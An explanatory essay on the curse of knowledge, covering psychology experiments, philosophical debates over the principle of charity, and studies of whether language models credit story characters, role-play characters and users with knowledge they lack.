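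The argument works only if you are a fairly typical member of the group you are judging. Students who already know a trivia answer probably learned it in a way their classmates could have, but a student who has just read the answer on an experimenter's screen did not. A doctor who learned a term at medical school can be sure that most patients never had that chance. A sensible check is to ask how you learned something and whether the other person could have learned it the same way.

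A habit that is usually accurate can still cause errors in unusual situations. Beattie and Beattie suggest that assuming shared knowledge may have been efficient when people lived in small groups whose members knew much the same things. They cite evidence that other primates don't show the bias, which may mean it is specific to humans but doesn't show that living in small groups explains it.

### One bias or several?

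If a single process caused all these errors, people especially prone to one should tend to be prone to the others. Bernstein's study tested this for hindsight bias and false-belief errors in people aged 3 to 98. The hindsight task was like the one with blurred pictures, but with real toys behind sheets covered in black dots. The sandbox task measured false-belief errors.

Hindsight bias again varied with age, but errors in the sandbox task stayed about the same throughout life. Among the 664 people who completed both tasks, the correlation between the two biases was −0.004, and it was close to zero in every age group.

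This may be weaker evidence of separate causes than it seems, because the sandbox task may have been too unreliable to reveal a connection. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent answers, the hindsight questions scored 0.86 and the sandbox questions only about 0.5. The measure of bias in the sandbox task is even less reliable, because it is the difference between people's errors on belief questions and on memory questions. If those two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the study could have detected a moderate link between the two biases. If the correlation were nearer 0.5, individual differences in measured bias would be almost entirely noise, and the study could have missed even a strong link.

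The earlier study of preschoolers found a link, but a study of children aged 3 to 13 found none. Bernstein's best estimate is that there is no link.

O'Connor and colleagues distinguish between failing to consider another person's perspective and considering it but still being biased by one's own. This distinction may matter more than the one between hindsight and false belief. An office worker might send a new colleague an email full of acronyms because it never occurred to them that the colleague was new. Another might think carefully about what the newcomer knows and still explain too little. A reminder to consider the newcomer's perspective would probably help the first worker but not the second, who has already considered it.

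Mistakes in the director task look more like the first kind, because nobody asks participants what the director knows. Mistakes in the earnings and hindsight experiments are of the second kind, because participants show the bias although researchers ask them directly what uninformed people would think. The bias is small or absent when the direct question is about a simple false belief.

Several mechanisms may contribute to that second kind of error. Ghrear and colleagues predicted in 2016 that inhibition, memory and fluency would work together, and that their importance would vary with age. Fluency has the clearest experimental support, because it can raise people's estimates of what others know even when they have no answer to suppress. But it poorly explains why someone reaches for an object hidden from the speaker after forgetting to consider what the speaker can see.

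## Does the principle of charity tell a better-informed interpreter to overattribute knowledge?

Psychologists consider it a mistake to assume that people share your knowledge when they have had no chance to acquire it, but some philosophers have made a similar assumption a rule. The principle of charity tells an interpreter to take a speaker's beliefs to be largely true, and the interpreter has to use their own judgment about what is true. If the interpreter knows more than the speaker, the principle seems to require them to credit the speaker with knowledge the speaker lacks. Whether it does depends on the version of the principle, which philosophers were revising by the early 1970s, well before the curse of knowledge was named.

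### Why Davidson needed charity

Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a language with no dictionary and no prior idea of what its speakers believe. He called this radical interpretation. Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on theories of interpretation, explains it using Davidson's example of a man, Kurt, who says "Es regnet". The interpreter notices that Kurt accepts this sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it isn't. To conclude that the sentence means "it is raining", the interpreter has to assume that Kurt is usually right about the weather. If Kurt were just as likely to be wrong, the interpreter couldn't use this pattern to work out what he meant.

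Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that charity breaks the circle between belief and meaning by holding belief steady while the interpreter works out meaning.

Davidson also thought that people need many true beliefs to have a false one about anything. Siantonas illustrates this with someone who says there is milk in the fridge. They may be wrong about the milk, but if they don't believe that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold or that it matters whether milk stays cold, there is little reason to think they are talking about milk and a fridge.

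This form of charity discourages an interpreter from attributing false beliefs, but doesn't require them to attribute every true one. If Kurt is in a room with the curtains closed and has no opinion about the weather, the interpreter doesn't have to attribute one to him. The conflict arises when Kurt has an opinion that the interpreter knows is wrong.

A cruder version of the principle comes closer to the curse of knowledge. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) described a rule of ascribing our own beliefs and desires to another person unless something else about the person prevents it. An interpreter who followed this rule would start with a curse weight of 1 and lower it only when they had to.

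Even a rule that favours true beliefs allows for some false ones, because it applies to everything a person says. If Sally says her ball is in the box when it is under a basket, an interpreter could make her statement true by deciding that "box" is her word for a basket. But she also calls shoeboxes and cereal boxes "boxes", and those statements would then be false. It is simpler to accept that she is wrong about the ball.

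Large or persistent mistakes are harder for a charitable interpreter to accommodate. Davidson doubted that anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat, since a person that wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas objects that the idea was reasonable before people had good evidence against it, such as the different stars visible from distant places. Aristotle argued against earlier thinkers who held it, and he presumably understood them. Davidson seems to treat a fact that modern readers know as if it had always been obvious.

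Colin McGinn raised a more extreme case in 1986. Suppose scientists keep a brain alive in a vat and stimulate it to give it normal experiences. Through a speech device, it reports a round red thing in front of it whenever an electrode sends a current into one of its visual areas. The interpreter knows about the electrode, but the brain doesn't. McGinn argued that Davidson's method would turn the report into a true statement about the electrode, because the electrode is what is present whenever the brain accepts the sentence. It is much more natural to say that the brain mistakenly thinks it sees something red.

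### The man with the martini

Richard Grandy had already given a more everyday example in 1973. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man he is looking at is not a philosopher and is really drinking water. The only person at the party with a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher.

An interpreter who knows all this could make Paul's statement true by taking it to be about the man in the garden. If Paul means the man in front of him, he is wrong about the drink and the profession. A rule that simply maximises true beliefs therefore favours the man in the garden, even though Paul has never seen or heard of him. The interpreter would credit Paul with a belief that only someone with the interpreter's knowledge could have.

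Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters should assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected much as their own are. They should ask what they themselves would think in the other person's position. Siantonas explains that in Paul's place we would have no thoughts about a stranger in the garden, but we might easily misjudge someone standing in front of us. The principle therefore lets interpreters attribute a false belief when the person's situation makes the mistake understandable.

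Grandy thought we should model others on ourselves because the main purpose of translation is to predict what people will do, and we can't do that if their beliefs and desires make no sense to us. Siantonas imagines a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will probably dance anyway. If we translate him instead as wanting to dance with an abacus, and as thinking this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal, we have no idea what he will do.

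The truth-maximising rule still fails if we count more of Paul's beliefs, such as his belief that the man he means is in front of him. Timothy Williamson devised a case that shows this, which McGlynn (2012) describes in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*. Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read a person's character and life story in their face. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms a long list of beliefs about her, all false. By coincidence, they are all true of Elsie, whom he has never met. If his "she" means Celia, he is right that she is standing in front of him but wrong about nearly everything else. The rule therefore picks Elsie, of whom nearly all his beliefs are true, even though he is obviously thinking about Celia.

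Williamson concluded that interpreters should maximise the knowledge they attribute to people, rather than the true beliefs. In his example, Emanuel can see that Celia is in front of him, so he knows that much about her. If his beliefs were about Elsie instead, they would be true only by luck and wouldn't count as knowledge. A person can know something only if they have some way of finding it out, so the rule to attribute as much knowledge as possible prevents the curse of knowledge here, even though it may sound like the same error.

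McGlynn doubts that knowledge explains the result. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror, so even his belief that she is standing in front of him is false. He has no other beliefs of that kind, and he knows nothing about her that would favour interpreting his thoughts as being about her. He still seems to be thinking about Celia. McGlynn accepts that it matters whether a person is causally connected to what they are thinking about, but does not think maximising knowledge is the right way to account for this.

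### Beliefs that a person's evidence supports

Davidson always allowed interpreters to attribute some errors. In 1973 he was already writing about "intelligible error" and how likely people are to make different kinds of mistake. Siantonas points out that Davidson moved within a single paper from maximising agreement between interpreter and speaker to optimising it. If the aim is to optimise agreement, an interpreter can accept that Paul is wrong, because it is easy to mistake a glass of water for a martini. But Davidson's interpreter still starts by presuming that the speaker's beliefs are true and makes exceptions for understandable mistakes, so the interpreter has to notice when an exception is due.

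Lewis made the speaker's evidence part of the rule. He asked what we should believe about a man called Karl if we knew every physical fact about him, including everything he had ever seen and heard. We should not give Karl those of our beliefs that he has had no reason to share, and we should give him the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. In Lewis's improved principle, there must be one method of reasoning that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If M is that method, then

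M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

Lewis's improved principle is very close to the standard that Camerer and colleagues later used to define the curse of knowledge. In their model, E(X | I₁) and E(X | I₀) apply the same reasoning to different information sets. In the lawsuit example, crude charity tells the lawyer to assume that the newspaper reader also gives the plaintiff a 90% chance, which is a curse weight of 1. Lewis's improved version tells the lawyer to attribute to the reader the reader's own estimate of 40%, which is a weight of 0. The improved principle therefore doesn't tell the lawyer to overattribute knowledge, but it does require the judgment that people under the curse get wrong.

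Lewis also required the beliefs and desires we ascribe to a person to give them good reasons for what they do. This requirement alone does not prevent us from overattributing knowledge. Suppose Vicki comes back and goes straight to the blue container, where she left her violin. She may believe the violin is there and want to play it. Or she may know, as we do, that it is in the red container, and want something else from the blue one. Both explanations make her action reasonable, but the first gives her a belief we don't share, and the second gives her a desire we have no reason to expect. Crude charity counts against both. The improved version favours the first, because Vicki was outside when her sister moved the violin. An interpreter who chose the second would credit her with too much knowledge and invent a motive to fit, as people may do with political opponents.

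Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also relies on what a person has had a chance to learn. His intentional stance predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. His main rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths relevant to the agent's interests that its experience so far has made available. Someone who spends an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not what fraction of the people there wear glasses.

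Dennett admits that this attributes slightly too much, because people forget things, and that it leaves out their false beliefs. He thinks that to attribute a false belief, we need to explain how the person acquired it, and that the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, you may believe something untrue that a friend tells you because you correctly believe that the friend is clever and honest. Vicki's mistake similarly depends on her accurate memory of where she put the violin.

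On both Lewis's and Dennett's accounts, a better-informed interpreter who follows the rule correctly will not credit Vicki with knowing where the violin is now. But the rule works only if the interpreter can tell what another person's experience has made available to them, which can be difficult. Dennett observes that we rarely believe people who watched someone load a gun and then say they didn't know it was loaded. Our disbelief is usually sensible. But hindsight can make a fact seem more available than it was, as with the small tumour on an early X-ray. Dennett excludes facts that are too hard for a person to detect, but a reviewer who knows where the tumour developed may underestimate how hard it was to detect.

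Grandy's principle has a similar weakness, because people who imagine themselves in someone else's position may still rely on their own knowledge. The traders in the 1989 market were in effect trying to apply Lewis's improved principle and still made the error, so interpreters can have a better principle and still be unable to follow it.

### What can experiments show about charity?

Philosophers use the principle of charity as a method for finding out what someone believes. They also use it to explain what makes it true that the person has those beliefs, whether or not anyone ever finds out. In this second use, charity is a condition on having beliefs.

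Lewis was concerned only with the second, how the physical facts make Karl's beliefs what they are. He wrote that he was "not really asking how we could determine these facts" about Karl. His imaginary interpreter, who knows every physical fact, is just a way to make the problem vivid. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that several common objections to Lewis's theory come from misunderstanding how it is supposed to work. Rejecting the theory because real interpreters are biased would certainly be a misunderstanding, since Vicki's beliefs stay the same even if 60 students overestimate what she knows.

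The experiments depend on this independence. To measure the lawyer's bias, a researcher needs to know what the newspaper reader thinks, and can find out by asking. The researcher and the reader speak the same language, so the researcher already knows what "40%" means. Experiments on earnings forecasts or hidden violins therefore don't test Davidson's problem, which is whether we would need charity to understand a completely unknown language.

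The two questions are still connected. Siantonas describes the usual reasoning that if we generally succeed in interpreting people, the way we do it must reflect something about what meaning and belief are. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson's case for norms of rationality in belief attribution depends on an inference from what a successful interpreter must do. But the curse of knowledge shows that some of what interpreters do makes them less successful. A philosopher who studies our habits of interpretation to learn what beliefs are therefore has to separate the habits that work from those that don't, and experiments can help.

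Experiments bear more directly on Dennett's view. He holds that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. If we expect Vicki to go to the red container and she goes to the blue one, that counts against the belief we attributed to her. Psychological findings matter less on Lewis's view, because he thought that common sense fixes what we mean by "belief" and that adding specialist scientific findings to the definition would change the subject.

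Even on Lewis's view, though, the experiments should affect how we interpret people who are interpreting others. If we assumed that the lawyer reasoned perfectly, we would take them to believe that the reader's estimate is 40%. But the lawyer says 60%, and the experiments give us good reason to think that they believe it. Lewis allowed for such errors by requiring only an approximate fit between people's beliefs and their evidence, and Dennett allowed for them by starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards.

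How much evidence we need before attributing such an error depends on how strict the principle of charity is. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett distinguished five levels of strictness, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. Their middle level allows us to judge people irrational if we have an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they go wrong. The experiments on the curse of knowledge provide at least part of such an account.

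### Goldman's case against charity

Alvin Goldman argued on psychological grounds that charity poorly describes how people interpret each other. One of his examples was an author who believes every statement in their own book but also admits that the book must contain a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true together. Most people understand the author immediately, but interpreters who insisted on consistency would be puzzled and look for another interpretation. Goldman thought people understand the author because they can imagine being in the same position, and he regarded egocentric errors as further evidence that people understand others through simulation.

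A defender of Davidson can reply that charity requires a person's beliefs to be coherent in general, and that one modest inconsistency among thousands of sensible beliefs doesn't threaten this coherence. A defender of Lewis can add that Goldman is describing a method of interpretation, while Lewis was describing a condition on having beliefs. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them grants much of Goldman's point. If charity tolerates any inconsistency that we find easy to understand, then interpretation depends largely on what we find easy to understand, as it does under Grandy's principle of humanity.

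The curse of knowledge by itself doesn't decide between Goldman and his opponents, because people would overestimate what others know whether they followed crude charity or let their own knowledge influence a simulation. The size of the error is more informative. Before Vicki starts to search, nothing in the violin story forces the reader to attribute a false belief to her, so crude charity would lead the reader to expect her to go to the red container. Most adults expect her to go to the blue one, and in the large replications knowing the violin's location added only about five points to the red container's rating. This is strong evidence that adults don't use crude charity in simple cases, but it is compatible with simulation and with the improved version of charity combined with a small bias.

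### Epistemic egocentrism

Jennifer Nagel applied the same psychological research to judgments about whether someone knows something. Suppose John is in a furniture shop, looking at a red table in normal light. Most people would say he knows that the table is red. If the story adds that a white table under a red spotlight would look the same, and that John hasn't checked the lighting, many people become less willing to say that he knows, although nothing about John, the table or the light has changed.

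In 2010, Nagel proposed that epistemic egocentrism, another name for the curse of knowledge, helps explain this change. Readers who are thinking about trick lighting find it hard to remember that John isn't. They judge him as if he had the same worry and had ignored it, which would make his belief careless. One might expect the curse to make readers credit John with too much knowledge, but here they overestimate how much of their own thinking he shares, so they deny him knowledge that he may well have.

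If Nagel is right, these cases are weak evidence for scepticism, the view that we know much less than we think. A sceptic can make almost any claim to knowledge seem doubtful by mentioning a remote way it could be wrong. On Nagel's account, part of the doubt comes from misjudging the person's point of view.

There are other explanations. Contextualists, such as Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose, hold that the standard for "knowing" something depends on the situation of the person using the word. Mentioning the spotlight may raise the standard, so readers can be right to say that John doesn't "know", even if they understand what he is thinking. Mikkel Gerken instead attributes the change to a bias in attention, in which people treat a possibility as relevant because they are focusing on it, without assuming that John is focusing on it too.

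The small effects in the violin task are a reason for caution about Nagel's explanation, because adults who are asked directly about another person's point of view usually describe it well. But readers of the furniture story are asked whether John knows something, and may not consider what he has in mind. Researchers could test the explanation by asking them whether John has thought about the lighting. If readers who deny that he knows the table's colour also tend to say he has thought about the lighting, this would support Nagel. If they recognise that he hasn't and still deny that he knows the colour, contextualism or Gerken's account would be a better explanation.

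## Do language models give characters and users knowledge they should lack?

A large language model, such as those used in ChatGPT, learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. That collection covers more subjects than any person could study, so the model is usually the better-informed side of a conversation. Researchers can also put a fact in the prompt, the model's input text, and ask the model to answer for someone who doesn't know it. This lets them give models many of the tests that psychologists designed for people.

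### The violin task

In a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot ran the violin task on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Across 1,350 trials, the characters' names, the object and the colours varied, but the story's structure stayed the same. As in the original study, the girl leaves her violin in the blue container, and the model is told that it is now in the red one (which has taken the blue one's place), in the purple one, or just in "another container".

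GPT-5 assigned the blue container a probability of about 100% in all three versions and at every level of effort. Its answers didn't change with what the prompt revealed about the violin, so the model's curse weight was zero, compared with about 0.06 for adults in the large replications.

An unbiased forecast can still be unrealistic. Even adults who didn't know where the violin was thought the girl might look in the old spot. Nobody has measured where people in her position actually look, so it is hard to say whether GPT-5's forecast is better than those adults' forecast.

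The older models failed, but not because of the curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12–35% and spread the rest across the other containers, as if the question were where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the prompt mentioned only "another container" and about 77% when the prompt specified which one. The curse of knowledge should have made its answers worse with the extra information.

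When GPT-4o went wrong in the informed versions, it put 100% on the container that now stood where the blue one had been. If the violin is in the red container, which stands in that spot, this looks exactly like projecting one's own knowledge onto the girl. In the version with the purple container, the violin is not in the container that stands in the old spot, so choosing by location and projecting knowledge give different answers.

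### Did GPT-5 already know the test?

The violin study appeared in 2007, and GPT-5's training text may include some of the many discussions of it. Changing the names and objects didn't affect the results, so the model was probably not relying on the exact wording. But it could have relied on the pattern of false-belief stories, which are common in psychology books and papers.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how average people would answer. GPT-5 predicted that they would give the blue container 80–85%, but people in the original study gave it 59–71%. Depending on the level of effort, 46–62% of the reasoning GPT-5 wrote before answering mentioned research findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Yongsatianchot points out that those studies typically used only two containers. In 15–21% of the reasoning, GPT-5 mentioned that people's own knowledge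 might influence their predictions, which is the effect the task measures.

GPT-5 had therefore learned a lot about this kind of experiment, but it did not reproduce the results of this one. Familiarity with false-belief puzzles may explain part of its perfect score, while memory of this specific study is a less likely explanation. The evidence is indirect, because asking GPT-5 how participants behave encourages it to answer about research, and so doesn't show what it relied on when it predicted the girl's behaviour. Its predictions do show that it overestimated how well people can set aside what they know.

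### What the word "thinks" can do

New stories reduce the problem of familiarity. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, each in 16 versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves the book to a basket while he is either watching or away. The passage stops before its last word, ending with either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave to "box" and "basket".

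GPT-3 favoured the right word in 74.5% of the passages, while 613 people who completed the same sentences were right 82.7% of the time. The researchers had excluded 543 other participants, most of whom failed simple questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. Among all participants who named one of the two places, excluded or not, accuracy was 73.1%, about the same as GPT-3's.

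GPT-3's errors depended on the wording. After "thinks", it tended to favour the object's original location. When the sentence only described what Sean did, it tended to favour the object's actual location, as the curse of knowledge would predict.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model scored 74.5%, no better than GPT-3. The average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in model size.

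People were also more likely to name the original place after "thinks", by an amount close to the middle of the range for models. This is plausibly because speakers often say "John thinks" when John may be wrong. Both people and models could learn this pattern from ordinary language without working out what John has seen.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested how far models depend on this pattern. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. By the end of the first stage, the two larger models tested usually gave the right answer for a character with a false belief, but only if the sentence included "thinks". Without that word, they favoured the object's true location and were right less than half the time. Later training,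 including practice at following instructions, improved the largest model's answers to these sentences.

The researchers then asked about the character who had moved the object and so knew where it was. When completing a sentence with "thinks", the largest model still favoured the wrong place, so some of its apparent success with false beliefs must have come from the word itself. It also struggled to say who had put the object in its first location, although that fact determines which character is likely to be mistaken.

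These OLMo models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which neither 2026 study tested. The results are better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do now. One model can answer a question about a false belief correctly because of a single word, and another can get it wrong because the question doesn't mention beliefs.

### From what someone believes to what they do

The stories in *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) leave out such clues. Ai2, the institute that developed the test, explains in its post *Applying theory of mind* that the stories avoid verbs such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to use common sense to work out what each person could have noticed. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. She can't see through the can, so she presumably doesn't know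 about the mould.

Each of the 1,147 stories comes with three questions, about what the person is aware of, what they will do next, and whether their behaviour makes sense. Someone who considers only what Mary knows will expect her to pay for the chips and see nothing odd about it, but someone who takes the mould into account may expect her to complain to the cashier, or think her foolish for buying the can.

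Gu and colleagues found that leading models were much better at identifying what characters knew than at using this to predict or judge the characters' actions. Performance also varied greatly between types of situation. Mistakes in judging actions matter most for interpretation, because a model can recognise that Mary doesn't know about the mould and still blame her as if she did. People may have made a similar mistake with Jessica, the uninformed political opponent.

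Newer models do better but are still inconsistent. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that asks several questions requiring the same reasoning about who knows what. The strictest measure gives credit only if a model answers all of them correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, while people scored 87.5.

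A model can score 67 on such a measure while getting far fewer than a third of the questions wrong. If there were six questions and it answered each correctly 94% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 69% of the time. The remaining weakness is in consistency, because the models' performance varied with how the question was asked more than people's did.

### Characters who repeat what they never heard

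Questions about a story at least make it clear that someone's knowledge is the topic. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) studied models that have to speak as the less-informed person. Some video games and simulations use a language model to write their characters' lines. The software gives the model its record of the scene, including who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, so the model receives facts that its character cannot know.

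In Zhang's opening example, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. The character should have answered that they were speaking Spanish, or that it was impossible to follow.

A character might also mention the warehouse by chance, so Zhang needed a way to separate guesses from leaks. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact, which names a different object and place. For each reply, Zhang checked whether it mentioned the fact from its own scene (the target) or the one from the twin (the foil), and calculated

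net use = share of replies that mention the target − share that mention the foil

If 80% of replies mention the target and 5% mention the foil, net use is 75 percentage points. A character who always guesses "the warehouse" will be right in one scene and wrong in its twin, so the guesses cancel out. A score of 100 means every reply mentioned its own scene's fact and none mentioned the twin's. Two people labelled samples of the replies by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring in 773 of 782 cases.

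In the first study, Zhang tested 11 open-weight models. Net use averaged 67 points when the scene record showed that the character did not speak the language, and 72 points when the speech was in English but the record marked it as inaudible. Every model was above 45 in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, characters almost never mentioned the target, so the information must have come from the speech.

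Part of the problem could be that the companion asks what was said, which pushes the model to supply details. Net use was highest, at 82 points, when the companion asked what the others had said. But it was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what they said, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

Misreading the record explains little of this. In separate prompts, Zhang asked the models whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, yet net use in the scenes they answered correctly was still 68 points. For inaudible speech, nine models passed, while the other two often misread the record. Sometimes a character claimed not to understand the speech and revealed its content in the same reply, as when one said that they couldn't understand a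 word, then added that it was something about the parking lot.

Zhang calls this a curse of knowledge, but when asked, most of these models correctly described what the character couldn't know. They then wrote lines that ignored those limits, so the closest human parallel is the director task, not the earnings and hindsight experiments.

The leak extended beyond speech. In a second study with new characters, net use was 61 points for actions that the character couldn't see and 72 for private messages sent to someone else. Leaked facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object from one to the other changed their choices by 49 to 63 points. The move should have no effect on a character with no information and would always change the choice of one who knew everything, so this corresponds to a curse weight of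 about 0.5 to 0.6. That is roughly ten times the figure for adults in the violin task, although the adults were predicting someone else's search and the models were playing the searcher.

### Do the leading models leak too?

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The table shows net use in percentage points when the companion asked what had been said. The last column gives results for the second study's simpler prompts for inaudible speech, before and after Zhang changed their format to match the first study's.

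| Model | Foreign speech | Inaudible speech | Inaudible speech, before and after format change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |
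| Average of 11 open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64 → 97 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. When the character could hear and understand the speech, they passed on its content in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply withholding speech in general. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leakage on foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

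DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem. In two families of smaller models, leaks even increased with size, from 14 points to 83 in one family. The smallest models may have leaked less because they were worse at understanding the foreign speech.

The low scores call for caution, because a single change of format raised some of them sharply. The format changes altered the general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question, but not what the character could hear. Net use by Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the record changed, and net use by Qwen3.8-27B rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. Both effects appeared again in 96 new scenes. A developer who tested either model only in the original format would have concluded that it seldom gave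 characters knowledge they should lack.

GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at zero after all the changes, so a model can learn to reliably limit a character to what it should know, at least in short scenes with one hidden fact. Because their training is not public, it is hard to say what they do differently.

### Why withholding information works better than instructions

Zhang suggests that the leaks come from the way fiction is written. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice, so a model trained on such writing may continue a scene as an all-knowing author would. To test this, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the author of the scene instead of speaking as the character. Net use was only six points lower than in role-play. This result fits the explanation, but it would also fit any other cause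 that affects both ways of writing.

If the model writes from the whole scene, telling it about the character's limits may not be enough. A sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language reduced leaks by 33 points, but six of the 11 models still had a net use between 39 and 69. A general rule that characters know only what they can perceive and understand reduced leaks by about 20 points, but it also made characters less likely to report things they were allowed to know.

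Reasoning before answering was no more dependable. Across seven open-weight models, it made no significant difference to leaks of foreign speech. It reduced leaks of inaudible speech by 8.5 points, but nearly all of that reduction came from one model. With reasoning, another model's leaks of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but the reply still revealed where the wallet was.

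Zhang had more success when models first listed what the character could perceive and then answered from the list, which cut leaks by about 65% on average. But the same model wrote both the list and the answer, and some of the lists contained the secret. In scenes with foreign speech, one model included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists. In the second study, Zhang had models filter the scene themselves, and they often removed too much. Qwen3.8-27B reported only that someone had said something in Japanese, even when its character spoke Japanese.

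The most effective remedy was to make this decision in software, which already had a record of what each character could perceive. Zhang used that record to rewrite the scene before the model received it. If Alex hid an envelope where the character couldn't see it clearly, the rewritten scene included only that Alex seemed to put something away. Average net use across the 11 models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters shared what they were allowed to know as readily as before. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% after the rewrite.

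Instructing a model to keep a secret leaves the secret in the prompt, and the model must then recognise it, track whose secret it is and keep it out of every sentence. Rewriting the prompt to remove the secret avoids this. The human puzzle experiments led to similar advice: have people make their predictions before they learn the answer. Since people can't unlearn an answer, the order matters for them, but a developer can remove the answer from the prompt later and run the model again.

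The method works only if the record of who perceived what is correct, and an ordinary conversation has no such record. It also can't remove what a model learned in training. A developer can use it to keep a private message from a model that plays a doctor in 1850, but the model will still know about antibiotics.

### Users who say they believe something false

What a model learned in training matters most when a user is mistaken about the world. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University tested 24 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true.

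*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about the study, reports that models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Stanford's interview with Zou, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they themselves believe people use. The model explains that this is a myth and asks for more context. Zou says models designed for reasoning also had difficulties.

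If this were the curse of knowledge, the models would be responding as if the user also knew the truth. They would also be following the cruder version of the principle of charity, by not attributing a belief that is false by their own standards. But the models may be correcting the claim instead of answering the question. People rarely say what they believe and immediately ask whether they believe it, so "Do I believe that?" could reasonably be taken as a request to check the claim. This explanation is less plausible for Zou's example, where the question is about a specific figure that the user has just given.

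The results for other people's beliefs favour the second explanation. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true beliefs. They could evidently attribute a false belief to someone, so the problem had more to do with the belief being the user's. Unlike Mary, a mistaken user is in the conversation and may want a correction.

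Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested the explanation more directly. They gave ten open-weight models 500 true and 500 false claims, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. One would expect this reversal from a model that is checking facts, because a user who doubts a false claim is right.

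The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In about 43% of 9,000 sampled answers, the model checked whether the claim was true. One model, for example, noted that the First Crusade was not an attempt to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and concluded that the user did not "suppose" that it was. When the claim was false, models were right 25% of the time if they checked the facts, compared with 76% if they did not.

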